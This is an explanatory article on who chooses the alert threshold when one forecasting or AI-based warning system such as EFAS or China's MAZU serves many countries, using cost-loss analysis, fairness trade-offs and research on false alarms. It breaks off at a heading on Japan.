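# Who sets the alarm threshold when one AI warning system serves many nations

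## What is a shared hazard warning system, and what does its alarm threshold do?

A hazard warning system collects measurements of the natural world, uses them to estimate whether a flood, storm, tsunami or earthquake threatens people, and gets a warning to those who can act on it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2023), the UN's weather agency, defines a multi-hazard early warning system as an integrated system that warns people of coming dangerous weather or climate events and informs how governments, communities and individuals respond.

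Official warnings come from a national authority, the agency a state has charged with issuing them on its territory. This is usually a weather service, a river agency or a civil protection office. The forecast behind the warning often comes from elsewhere, because few states can afford a global weather model or an ocean-wide network of instruments. A shared provider, which may be an intergovernmental centre, a government or a company, therefore runs a forecasting or warning system for many countries.

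The alarm threshold is how severe and how likely an event must be before the system issues an alert, and someone has to choose it. A lower threshold means fewer missed floods but more false alarms. When dozens of countries depend on one system, the choice can bind people who had no part in making it.

### One forecast, several countries

Between 13 and 16 September 2024, Storm Boris brought record rainfall to central Europe. *Storm Boris and European flooding September 2024*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports 27 deaths and severe flooding in parts of Austria, Czechia, Slovakia, Poland, Romania and Hungary. ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that also does the computing for the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), an EU service that forecasts river flows across the continent.

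The first very strong signal of a severe flood came from the EFAS run of 9 September, four days before the storm. According to ECMWF, that run pointed to extreme flows in large parts of the basin of the Oder, in western Poland and along its borders with Czechia and Germany. The next day's run extended the signal to the upper Danube in Austria. The 9 September run thus gave information about both Poland and Czechia at the same time, and both countries depended on the same steps to turn it into a warning.

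Those steps begin with observations of the weather and the rivers, which are much denser in some places than in others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that some European countries have more weather stations of global standard than all of Africa (Global Issues, *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives*, 2026). Where a river is ungauged, meaning no instrument measures its flow or level, forecasters have nothing to check a model against. Parodi (2026) reports in *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* that ECMWF's simulations suggest extra observations could cut forecast uncertainty by more than 30% in parts of Africa.

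Observations can also fail when they are most needed. In August 2026 a glacier collapsed in Nepal, sending down rock, ice and water that left thousands of people dead, injured or missing. Monsoon flood warning systems were in place, but the torrent swept many people away before they could transmit the data that would have triggered a warning, according to Jessop, Aquino and Sharma (2026), in *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks*. A headmaster who had received no official alert evacuated 900 pupils on his own judgement. Phone calls from further up the valley saved lives that day.

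EFAS then feeds weather forecasts into LISFLOOD, a hydrological model that calculates how rain moves through soil and streams into rivers. The model runs twice a day and forecasts up to ten days ahead in six-hour steps, on a grid of squares roughly 1.4 kilometres wide.

Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors at the start of a weather forecast grow as the days pass. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 30 of 50 equally weighted runs put the river above a certain flow, the probability of exceeding that flow is 60%. The present version of EFAS uses 51 runs from ECMWF's ensemble and 20 from COSMO, a regional weather model whose runs reach only five days ahead. ECMWF's *Flood Summary Products* also lists two single forecasts, one from the German weather service and one from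 an AI model. EFAS weights each input and combines them all into one total probability.

According to ECMWF, the EFAS threshold for a formal flood notification is a total probability of at least 50% that the river will exceed its 5-year flood. The flood must also be forecast to start more than 48 hours but less than seven days ahead, and the catchment, the area that drains into the river at the forecast point, must exceed 1,000 square kilometres. The emailed notification lists the river basin, the country, the expected start and the earliest peak. Every EFAS partner in a cross-border basin receives it, so the Czech partner also gets an email about a flood that threatens only the Polish stretch of the Oder.

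Human judgement is also part of this process. Dutch Water Sector reports that EFAS specialists assess the likelihood of high water on Europe's major rivers twice a day, and that they needed additional analyses and consultations to keep their assessments up to date during the run of storms that hit the Iberian Peninsula in early 2026.

The public does not receive the EFAS email. National authorities issue warnings on their own scales, which differ between countries. On 11 February 2026, a European Commission bulletin on GDACS, the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System of the UN and the EU, put Poland's Noteć river at level 2 on a three-level scale and three regions of Portugal at level 2 on a two-level scale. During Storm Boris, the national alert levels were water heights at particular gauges. A map from GDACS (2024) for 16 September shows one station at nearly 800 centimetres, where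 the highest alert level was 380, and another at 564, where the highest was 520.

Action is the last step, and the one that saves lives. WMO's *Lessons learned from the September 2024 Floods in the Czech Republic* (2025) credits better flood forecasting and disaster management with notably reducing the damage. According to EUSDR Priority Area 5, the environmental-risks branch of the EU's Danube strategy, a forum of Danube countries that reviewed the same floods concluded that coordinated forecasting across borders works. Both conclusions come from bodies that build or promote such systems, and no one can observe how the same floods would have gone without them. Action is the weakest step in poorer countries. Jessop and colleagues cite a global poll in which fewer than half of the people who received a warning in low-income and lower-middle-income countries were able to act on it, compared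 with three-quarters in upper-middle-income countries.

### The two numbers

The EFAS rule has two main thresholds. The hazard threshold, a 5-year flood, sets how severe an event must be to count. The probability threshold, 50%, sets how likely that event must be in the forecast before EFAS issues an alert.

The hazard threshold here is a return period, the average interval between events at least as large. A river reaches its 5-year flow once in five years on average, so the chance in any year is 20%. The 20-year flow, which the forecast of 9 September 2024 showed on the Oder, has a 5% chance each year. Despite the name, two 5-year floods can come in consecutive years, and the chance of at least one in any five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, about 67%.

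Return periods are useful to a shared provider because the same one, such as "once in five years", can be applied to very different rivers. An ordinary flow on the Danube would be a catastrophe on a mountain stream, so no single figure in cubic metres per second could work for both. But a return period measures how rare a flood is, which is a poor guide to the damage it does. A 5-year flood may leave a town behind a high embankment dry while flooding the ground floors of a town on an open flood plain downstream.

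The probability threshold matters most when the forecast is uncertain. Suppose the total probability of exceeding the 5-year flow is 40% in a basin that two countries share. Under the EFAS rule, neither country receives a formal notification. If the threshold were 30%, the same forecast would trigger one for both. The other conditions are also choices. For example, a village on a catchment of 900 square kilometres gets no formal notification, however certain its flood is, because the catchment is too small.

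### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is an alert followed by the event, a miss is an event without an alert, and a false alarm is an alert without the event. The usual measures of a warning system are based on these counts. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of events that an alert preceded. Precision is the share of alerts that the event followed. The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that no event followed, or one minus precision.

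The table shows an invented river basin with 20 floods on record and one forecasting system. Only the probability threshold changes from row to row.

| Probability threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 13 | 2 | 35% | 78% | 22% |
| 50% | 12 | 8 | 6 | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| 30% | 16 | 4 | 12 | 80% | 57% | 43% |

Lowering the alarm threshold from 50% to 30% catches four more floods and adds six false alarms. No row is a mistake, and all three use the same forecast. That forecast is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the events it puts at 30% happen. Better calibration makes the counts in each row more predictable, but it doesn't determine which row a country should want. A forecast that separates floods from near-floods more sharply improves every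 row, but a country still has to choose among them.

Engineers often combine precision and recall into a single number, the F-beta score, and pick the threshold that maximises it. The score is (1 + β²) × hits / [(1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false alarms], where beta sets how much recall counts relative to precision. In the table, beta = 1 gives 0.63 for the 50% threshold and 0.67 for the 30% threshold, so the 30% threshold is chosen. With beta = 0.5, which favours precision, the scores are 0.65 and 0.61, and the 50% threshold is chosen. Whoever picks beta is therefore deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even though the calculation looks neutral. Economists make the same judgement openly through the cost-loss ratio, the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protecting would prevent, which differs between countries.

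### Who runs shared systems, and how far they reach

Intergovernmental centres such as ECMWF are the oldest type of shared provider in weather forecasting. Parodi reports that since June 2026 ECMWF has given every national weather and river service in the WMO's membership free access to a set of its forecast data, at a resolution of about nine kilometres, so that each can run its own local model. A service that takes only this data sets both thresholds itself. EFAS partners receive something closer to a finished judgement, because EFAS applies the notification rule before it sends the email.

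One government may also provide warnings to other countries. The United States runs the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, which serves countries around the Pacific. In July 2025 the centre issued its first threat messages within ten minutes of an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 near Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. In the Galápagos, Ecuador moved more than 2,300 people out of high-risk areas hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived, according to Global Issues.

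China has taken on the same role with MAZU, the China Meteorological Administration's AI-based platform. It combines satellite observations, AI forecasting, monitoring and warning tools, and its public cloud version offers more than 200 products, according to ARY News' *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system* (2026). In July 2026 China announced that it would help 30 countries use MAZU over the following five years. Customised versions already run in Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Jordan, Sri Lanka, Mongolia and Djibouti. Pakistani and Chinese meteorologists built forecasting tools together and connected Pakistan's radar to the platform, while Jordan's version supports warnings in Arabic. An upgrade for Djibouti, due in service by the end of 2026, will reduce the forecast grid spacing from nine kilometres to three.

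MAZU's wider reach is harder to establish. In June 2026, China Daily's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026) reported that more than 40 national weather agencies were using the cloud version. By August, Jiefang Daily's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026) reported that more than 40 countries had "tested" it, and that a separate AI agent for city warnings was in use in 35 countries and regions. A country that has tested MAZU may not use it to issue warnings, so the seven customised deployments are a firmer measure of its reach.

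Companies are the newest type of provider. Google publishes flood forecasts and flood levels for rivers in many countries. It also sends earthquake alerts to the public on Android phones without going through a national authority.

Each year the UN tracks how many countries could turn a shared forecast into a warning at home. In the latest count, 136 countries, 70% of the total, report having a multi-hazard early warning system, 17 more than in March 2025. The count comes from the 2026 edition of WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, co-produced with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and published on 11 November 2026. WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025) put the earlier figure at 119.

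Governments reported these figures themselves, and the headline number overstates their capability. Only 64 of the 136 countries have capability in all four areas that the UN measures: knowledge of risk, detection and forecasting, spreading the warning, and preparedness to respond. Jessop and colleagues found in a draft of the report that just 38 countries have a fully working cell-broadcast system, which sends a message to every phone in a chosen area. The UN wants warning systems to protect everyone on Earth by the end of 2027, but the head of its disaster office considers that unlikely.

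The report also finds that disaster mortality is 6.1 times higher in countries with limited to moderate warning systems than in those with substantial to comprehensive ones. Richer countries tend to have better warnings, sturdier houses and more hospitals, so the warnings probably account for only part of the gap.

### Where AI enters the chain

AI has advanced furthest in forecasting. AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, predicts the atmosphere using patterns learned from past weather data, whereas older models solve the equations of physics. It became an input to EFAS and its worldwide counterpart GloFAS in 2025, according to a presentation by Prudhomme. The Storm Boris forecast was made in 2024, before this change. AIFS still supplies only one of dozens of weather forecasts, and LISFLOOD still calculates river flow. MAZU relies on AI more heavily and has an AI model for sand and dust that runs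 much faster than a conventional one.

Software can detect an earthquake from the shaking that ordinary phones record. AI can also draft or translate an alert and help to send it. The MAZU system for cities includes automated, real-time broadcasting of weather alerts. This kind of automation makes the threshold more important, because if no forecaster checks an alert first, the threshold alone determines whether it goes out. PreventionWeb's *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems*, which surveys AI across all four areas of warning, calls for human oversight of life-safety decisions and clear accountability.

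Much of the experience with sharing a threshold nevertheless comes from services that rest on physical models, including the Pacific tsunami service and, for most of its history, EFAS. These services are useful precedents for how countries can divide the decision, because a national authority that receives a 40% probability faces the same choice whether a neural network or physical equations produced it.

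## Why is there no single correct threshold for every country?

Whether a 40% chance of flooding justifies an alert depends on how much acting would cost and how much loss it would prevent. Both differ between countries, so two national authorities can read the same forecast, reason correctly and still want different probability thresholds.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a town can protect itself from a flood at a cost C, which might cover an evacuation and a day's lost trade. If the town does nothing and the flood comes, it loses L. The forecast probability of the flood is p, and we assume for now that protection works completely.

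A town that protects itself pays C whether or not the river floods. A town that does nothing pays L only if the flood comes, so over many days with flood probability p, its average expense is p × L. Protecting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, so the best probability threshold is the cost-loss ratio. A town that spends 1 to save 10 should act above 10%, and a town that spends 4 to save 10 should act above 40%.

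Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, an ECMWF paper, traces the model to the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström, who wrote on the value of weather warnings in 1922. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy applied it to orchard owners and found ratios between 0.02 and 0.05. Other studies that Richardson cites found ratios of 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for winter road gritting. All these users should act on probabilities far below 50%. Evacuating a city costs far more than any of these precautions, so the figures are of little help in estimating a national authority's ratio. Richardson also concludes that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's cost-loss ratio, and this applies to national authorities too.

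### One forecast, two countries

In this invented example, a calibrated forecast covers 1,000 days in each of two countries and gives one of three probabilities each day.

| Forecast probability | Days | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 |

Each country pays C to act on each alert and L for each missed flood. L is 10 in both countries. C is 1 in country A and 4 in country B, perhaps because B would have to stop a large port.

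| Probability threshold | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Country A pays | Country B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 64 | 18 | 280 | 580 |
| 40% | 24 | 16 | 30 | 340 | 460 |

At the 10% threshold, for example, country A's loss is 1 for each of 100 alerts and 10 for each of 18 misses. Country A does better with the 10% threshold and country B with the 40% one, so any shared threshold is worse for at least one of them.

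A and B disagree only about the 60 days with a 20% forecast. On each of those days, protection prevents an average loss of 2, so it is worthwhile for A, which pays 1 for it, but not for B, which pays 4. A compromise threshold of 15% or 25% would not resolve this, because the provider would still have to either alert on those days or stay silent.

Country B would do better with no forecast than with the 10% threshold. If it never protected itself, 54 floods would cost it 540, compared with 580 under that threshold. A good forecast can thus leave a country worse off when someone else chooses the threshold.

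Choosing the shared threshold with the lowest total loss, which is 40% (800 against 860 for 10%), assumes that a loss of 1 matters equally in both countries. If A is poorer, and each unit of loss hurts its people more than twice as much as it hurts B's, the 10% threshold is better. If each country uses its own threshold, the total is 740 and nobody has to compare the importance of losses in the two countries.

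### What the rule takes for granted

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If floods followed only 8% of the forecasts that gave a 20% chance, country A would be wrong to act on them. Richardson notes that forecasters can usually correct such a bias by relabelling the probabilities, but this requires a record of past floods, which ungauged rivers lack.

The rule also assumed that protection works completely. Richardson instead replaces L with the part of the loss that acting can prevent. This matters a great deal for poorer countries. Suppose that country A's alerts still cost 1, but few people have transport or shelter, so acting saves only 4 of the 10. A's best threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and it should no longer issue alerts on days with a 20% risk. This calculation implies that a country whose people are least able to respond should warn them less often, but it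 treats the lack of transport and shelter as fixed. A government could spend money on buses and shelters, which would make the lower threshold worthwhile again.

Minimising average expense is a choice, and a government that could not recover from a single huge loss may prefer to pay C more often than that goal requires. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much the user prefers one outcome to another. He thinks most users are probably averse to risk, and such users should act at lower probabilities than C/L. Utility can also account for deaths, which have no market price, but a government still has to decide how much weight to give them.

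The model also treats each day separately, but if false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the true cost of an alert includes some of the losses from the next flood.

A national authority can do many things besides evacuating. Moving pumps into position is cheap and justified at a probability of a few per cent, whereas emptying a hospital is not. In *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Woo (2017) sorts the possible actions in an earthquake crisis by the ratio of loss prevented to cost, the inverse of the cost-loss ratio, and allows for uncertainty in both this ratio and the probability. On this approach, even one country has several correct thresholds, one for each action.

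### The value choice inside a score

Developers who don't know C and L often choose the threshold with the highest F-beta score instead. A higher beta gives misses more weight. With beta = 1 (F1), the 40% threshold in the two-country example scores 0.51 and the 10% threshold scores 0.47. With beta = 2 (F2), the 10% threshold scores 0.57 and the 40% threshold scores 0.47. The two thresholds score the same at a beta of about 1.22. A developer who picks F1 because it is the usual default favors country B, probably without knowing it. Europe's flash-flood rule also depends on a choice of beta.

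The developer's choice of beta implies a cost-loss ratio, because one more alert day raises the score only if the probability of a flood on that day exceeds F/(1 + β²), where F is the score already reached. An F1 score of 0.51 gives a threshold of 0.51/2, or about 26%, and an F2 score of 0.57 gives 0.57/5, or about 11%. These thresholds depend on F, which depends on how common floods are and how well the model predicts them. So the same beta implies different cost-loss ratios on a well-measured river and a poorly measured one, even if a flood would do the same damage on both.

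Scores that don't involve a threshold have a similar problem. The Brier skill score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, equals the total benefit to a set of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real ratios seem to cluster near the low end. Richardson gives the example of heavy rain that fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but they scored 0.65 on another common measure, the ROC skill score. The ROC skill score tracks the benefit to the users who gain most, and for rare events those are users with low ratios.

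The same issue came up with EFAS. Cloke, Pappenberger and colleagues (2017), in *How do I know if I've improved my continental scale flood early warning system?*, re-ran its forecasts for 2012 and 2013 on 768 river catchments, with every combination of its weather inputs. A standard measure of forecast skill had almost no correlation with the value of the warnings (0.01 on average). They measured value by the number of hits and left out false alarms, citing earlier work that found them cheap in early warning. That may be reasonable for comparing weather inputs while the warning rules stay the same. It would fail as a guide to the threshold, because a service that alerts every day never misses a flood, and false alarms are not cheap for country B.

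### Rare floods and unavoidable false alarms

Countries also differ in how often the hazard strikes (the base rate). Suppose a system catches 80% of floods everywhere and sends an alert on 2% of days without a flood. Over 10,000 days, two countries would see the following.

| Floods come on | Floods | Hits | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of days | 500 | 400 | 190 | 32% |
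| 0.5% of days | 50 | 40 | 199 | 83% |

The system performs equally well in both countries by two reasonable measures. But five in six alerts in the second country are false, because that country has many more quiet days on which a false alert can occur.

A country that raises its hazard threshold to get alerts only for catastrophes should expect more false alarms for every hit, unless the model predicts catastrophes better than smaller floods. Severe floods are rarer, with a 20% chance of a 5-year flood in any given year and a 1% chance of a 100-year flood.

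Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. If r is the base rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of event-free days that bring an alert, then

f = r/(1 − r) × (1 − precision)/precision × hit rate

Precision is 68% in the first country. For the second country to match that while still catching 80% of its floods, its false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%. Its authority could raise the probability threshold to cut false alarms, but then it would catch fewer floods. So two countries with different base rates and the same precision cannot have both the same hit rate and the same false positive rate.

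Chouldechova was writing about criminal justice, where the argument began. Some American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at such different rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

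Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for probabilities, before anyone applies a threshold. The proof concerns any two groups of cases, so the groups can just as well be the days in two countries. Three conditions all look like fair treatment:

- The forecast is calibrated in each country separately.
- Days with a flood get the same average forecast probability in both countries.
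- Days without a flood get the same average forecast probability in both countries.

The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the forecast is perfect. Let r be a country's base rate, y the average forecast probability on flood days, and x the average on flood-free days. Calibration makes the average forecast over all days equal the base rate, so (1 − r)x + ry = r, which gives x = (1 − y) × r/(1 − r).

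In the two-country example, r is 5.4%, y is 32% and x is 3.9%. In a country where floods are ten times rarer and the average on flood days is also 32%, x has to be about 0.4%. The two countries can have the same x only if y is 100% and x is zero, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect forecasts.

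A shared provider told to "treat all members equally" also needs to know which measure to equalize. People who receive alerts care about precision, because they see how many alerts turn out to be false, while people whose homes flood care about the hit rate, the share of floods that the system warned about. Equalizing one measure across countries generally leaves the other unequal, so someone has to decide which inequality is acceptable.

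Return periods partly solve this problem. If the hazard threshold is a 5-year flood everywhere, every river point has about the same base rate by definition, so the theorem no longer rules out equal treatment. Treatment may still be unequal, because forecasts are sharper where instruments are dense. Return periods also have the drawback that equally rare floods do very unequal damage. Hazards with a fixed physical threshold, such as a one-metre wave, still have unequal base rates, because some coasts see that wave far more often than others.

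A provider should also be careful about equalising error rates for its own sake. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a group's false positive rate can fall without any benefit to the group. In the two-country example, the 10% threshold produces 64 false alarms on 946 flood-free days, a rate of 6.8%. If the service also monitors 1,000 dry-season days when no flood is possible, the rate drops to 3.3%, but people hear just as many false alarms. Worse predictions can also lower the false positive rate in some circumstances, so a provider could meet an equal-error target by giving one country a poorer forecast.

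### Can forecasters leave the values to someone else?

Philosophers of science have argued about this for over seventy years. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Tests might give the same probability that a batch of polio vaccine is safe and that a batch of roller-skate bearings is sound, and a sensible inspector could still pass the bearings and reject the vaccine. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. A forecaster deciding whether to announce that the Oder will flood faces this risk either way, because the flood may not come after a warning or may come without one.

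Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, because one hypothesis serves many decisions. A doctor may want the vaccine for a child and a vet may want it for a pet monkey, and no single verdict suits both. The strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Countries A and B are in the same position as the doctor and the vet. If a shared provider set its threshold to suit its most vulnerable member, country B would end up paying 580.

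Seismologists reached a similar view after the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy. Early that year a swarm of small earthquakes shook the area, and an amateur's predictions of a large one alarmed residents. According to Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake, perhaps a hundredfold, but it was still so low that a false alarm was over 100 times as likely as a missed earthquake. The authorities let themselves be drawn into answering yes or no to whether a larger earthquake was coming. They could not know, and their reassurances sounded like a no. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

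Jordan then chaired the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for the Italian government. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), separates scientists' advisories, which state the probability of a dangerous event, from the protocols that set which actions follow from which probabilities. The commission wanted civil protection authorities to fix those thresholds in advance, based on cost-benefit analysis where possible. In terms of the cost-loss rule, scientists supply p and the authority supplies C/L.

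The daily probability of a large earthquake usually stays below 1%, even during a swarm. At 1%, an action is worthwhile only if it would prevent losses of more than 100 times its cost when an earthquake strikes. Checking emergency supplies may meet that standard, but evacuating a city rarely will.

Since 1991, California's earthquake council has generally used four alert levels, based on the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within three days. The lowest starts at 0.1% and the highest at 25%. Officials' responses to these levels have varied. The state issued a public advisory after a magnitude 4.1 earthquake near the San Andreas fault in 2001. It did not issue one after a magnitude 4.8 earthquake closer to the fault in 2009, although the council put the chance of a major earthquake at 1 to 5%.

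Jeffrey admitted that his position had problems and took one of Rudner's objections particularly seriously. A scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that 20% is the right figure, so the scientist must still judge whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* develops this point with the case of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Scientists who study whether dioxin causes cancer must choose a level of statistical significance, decide whether borderline growths on a slide are cancerous, and assume either that there is a safe dose or that there isn't. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States that did not. The public never sees many of these choices, so it cannot correct for them.

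Flood forecasting involves similar hidden choices. Cloke and colleagues found that the best mixture of weather forecasts for EFAS changed when they optimised for the value of warnings instead of forecast skill. The total probability that EFAS compares with its 50% threshold therefore depends partly on what its developers decided to optimise. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024), a review of earthquake forecasting systems worldwide, notes that setting up such a system also involves several choices that are far from trivial.

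Not everyone accepts Douglas's conclusion. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, and that whether to believe something and whether to act on it are separate questions. MacGillivray (2019) wants value judgements made openly in a structured decision analysis, not informally within the risk assessment. Neither argument makes the alarm threshold value-neutral, because an alarm is an action and setting its threshold is therefore a practical decision.

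Hidden choices in the forecast probably matter less for floods than for dioxins, at least on rivers with long records. If a modeller's caution inflates the probabilities, floods will follow fewer than 20% of the 20% forecasts, and anyone can check this. Regulators could not check the safe dose of dioxin in this way. Forecasters also have little chance to check their probabilities on a river with few measurements, or for an earthquake that comes once in several centuries.

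### When the alert has to go out by itself

Jeffrey's reply assumes that somebody receives the probability and has time to decide. That is true of a national weather service reading an ensemble forecast four days before a storm, but not of a siren or phone alert triggered by software, which has to turn the probability into a yes or a no. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that the form in which scientific advisers must communicate their results can force them to make value judgements, whatever they would prefer. A developer who programs a system to sound at 50% has made Rudner's choice for everyone in range. Sending nothing is a choice too, and in the two-country example even the lower threshold leaves 18 floods without an alert.

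Jeffrey also mentioned the option of the scientist making a separate decision for each use, which suits automatic systems better. A shared provider can run one model with a separate threshold for each country. The national authority sets its threshold in advance, when there is time to argue about ports, hospitals and the value of lives, and the software only compares p with that number. This keeps the commission's separation between hazard and decision, even though no official is involved on the day. Separate thresholds are also how the two countries reach the total of 740.

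An alert sent by radio or mobile network can cross a border, and people on the other side will hear an alarm set to the neighbouring country's threshold. A 10% threshold also works as the authority intended only if the forecast is calibrated in that country, and a system calibrated on rivers elsewhere may not be.

People within each country also need different thresholds, as Jeffrey's doctor and vet do. A care home that needs six hours to move its residents should act at a lower probability than a family with a car. The authority can set two levels, perhaps a message to get ready at 10% and an order to leave at 40%, if people understand the difference.

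Finally, some authorities will never choose a threshold, because they lack the staff or the data, or because no official wants to be responsible for it. The software still needs one to run, so in those countries the provider's default applies.

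## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

The cost-loss rule leaves out the possibility that a false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next alert. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable.

Summaries of the research disagree on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that false alarms generally do not weaken people's response as long as people understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that, over time, people become less likely to act early on hazards with a high false alarm ratio.

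### How falling compliance raises the best threshold

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added compliance, the share of people who act on a warning, to the cost-loss rule. They first apply the rule to the fable. Answering a cry costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. The boy was therefore right to cry at a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of such cries could be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

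Roulston and Smith's simplest case assumes that all forecast probabilities are equally common and that compliance, the share of people who act on a warning, equals the probability threshold t. With a 30% threshold, 30% of people act. When protection is very cheap compared with the loss, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to compliance times the hit rate, or t × (1 − t²). This is largest when 3t² = 1, which gives a threshold of about 58%. The ordinary cost-loss rule would put the threshold close to zero. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify that choice.

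The 58% figure depends on an assumed link between threshold and compliance, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood. They tried a range of links and also made confident forecasts rarer. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and users who were only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cut the expected cost by more than half. With very intolerant users and rare events, the saving was under 5%, because people acted only on near-certain forecasts, which were rare. The Met Office's 60% threshold seems to fit this last case, so even if it was the best threshold, it gained little.

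The same reasoning can change country A's choice in the earlier two-country example. When everyone heeded the alerts, A lost 280 with a 10% threshold and 340 with a 40% threshold. Suppose instead that 60% of people heed alerts at the 10% threshold and 90% at the 40% threshold.

| Probability threshold | Share who heed alerts | Cost of acting | Losses in floods with an unheeded alert | Losses in missed floods | Total |
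|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 60 | 144 | 180 | 384 |
| 40% | 90% | 36 | 24 | 300 | 360 |

Country A now prefers the 40% threshold, as it would whenever compliance at the 10% threshold is less than about 77% of compliance at the 40% threshold. If 90% of people heed alerts at the 40% threshold, A prefers it when fewer than about 69% would heed them at the 10% threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the false alarm ratio from 40% to 64% in this example, so A needs to know whether that increase would cut compliance from 90% to below 69%.

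### Tornado warnings in the United States

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and much of the research concerns them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed more than 20,000 tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, after allowing for other factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the advance warning. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher.

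Casualties don't directly show what people did when the warning came. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports telephone interviews with 804 people, each held within about a month after one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Each additional percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio reduced the odds that a household took any protective action by about 2%. The effect on taking shelter was more than twice as strong. Yet people did not seem to know the ratio. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50%. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

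Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, got a different answer from a larger sample of 4,162 people, whom they surveyed online in 12 southeastern states in 2016. On average, people estimated that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false, but 87% were. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them.

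Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms, whereas places with many false alarms also differ in other ways. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had 354 psychology students run an imaginary road-salting company. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), one group received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 were false alarms (64%), and another received 56, of which 38 were false (68%). The second group followed the advice less often, trusted it less and earned less. The effect was moderate, and cutting false alarms slightly below 64% brought no significant improvement. Giving participants the probability of freezing improved compliance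 and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

### Floods and tsunamis in Japan

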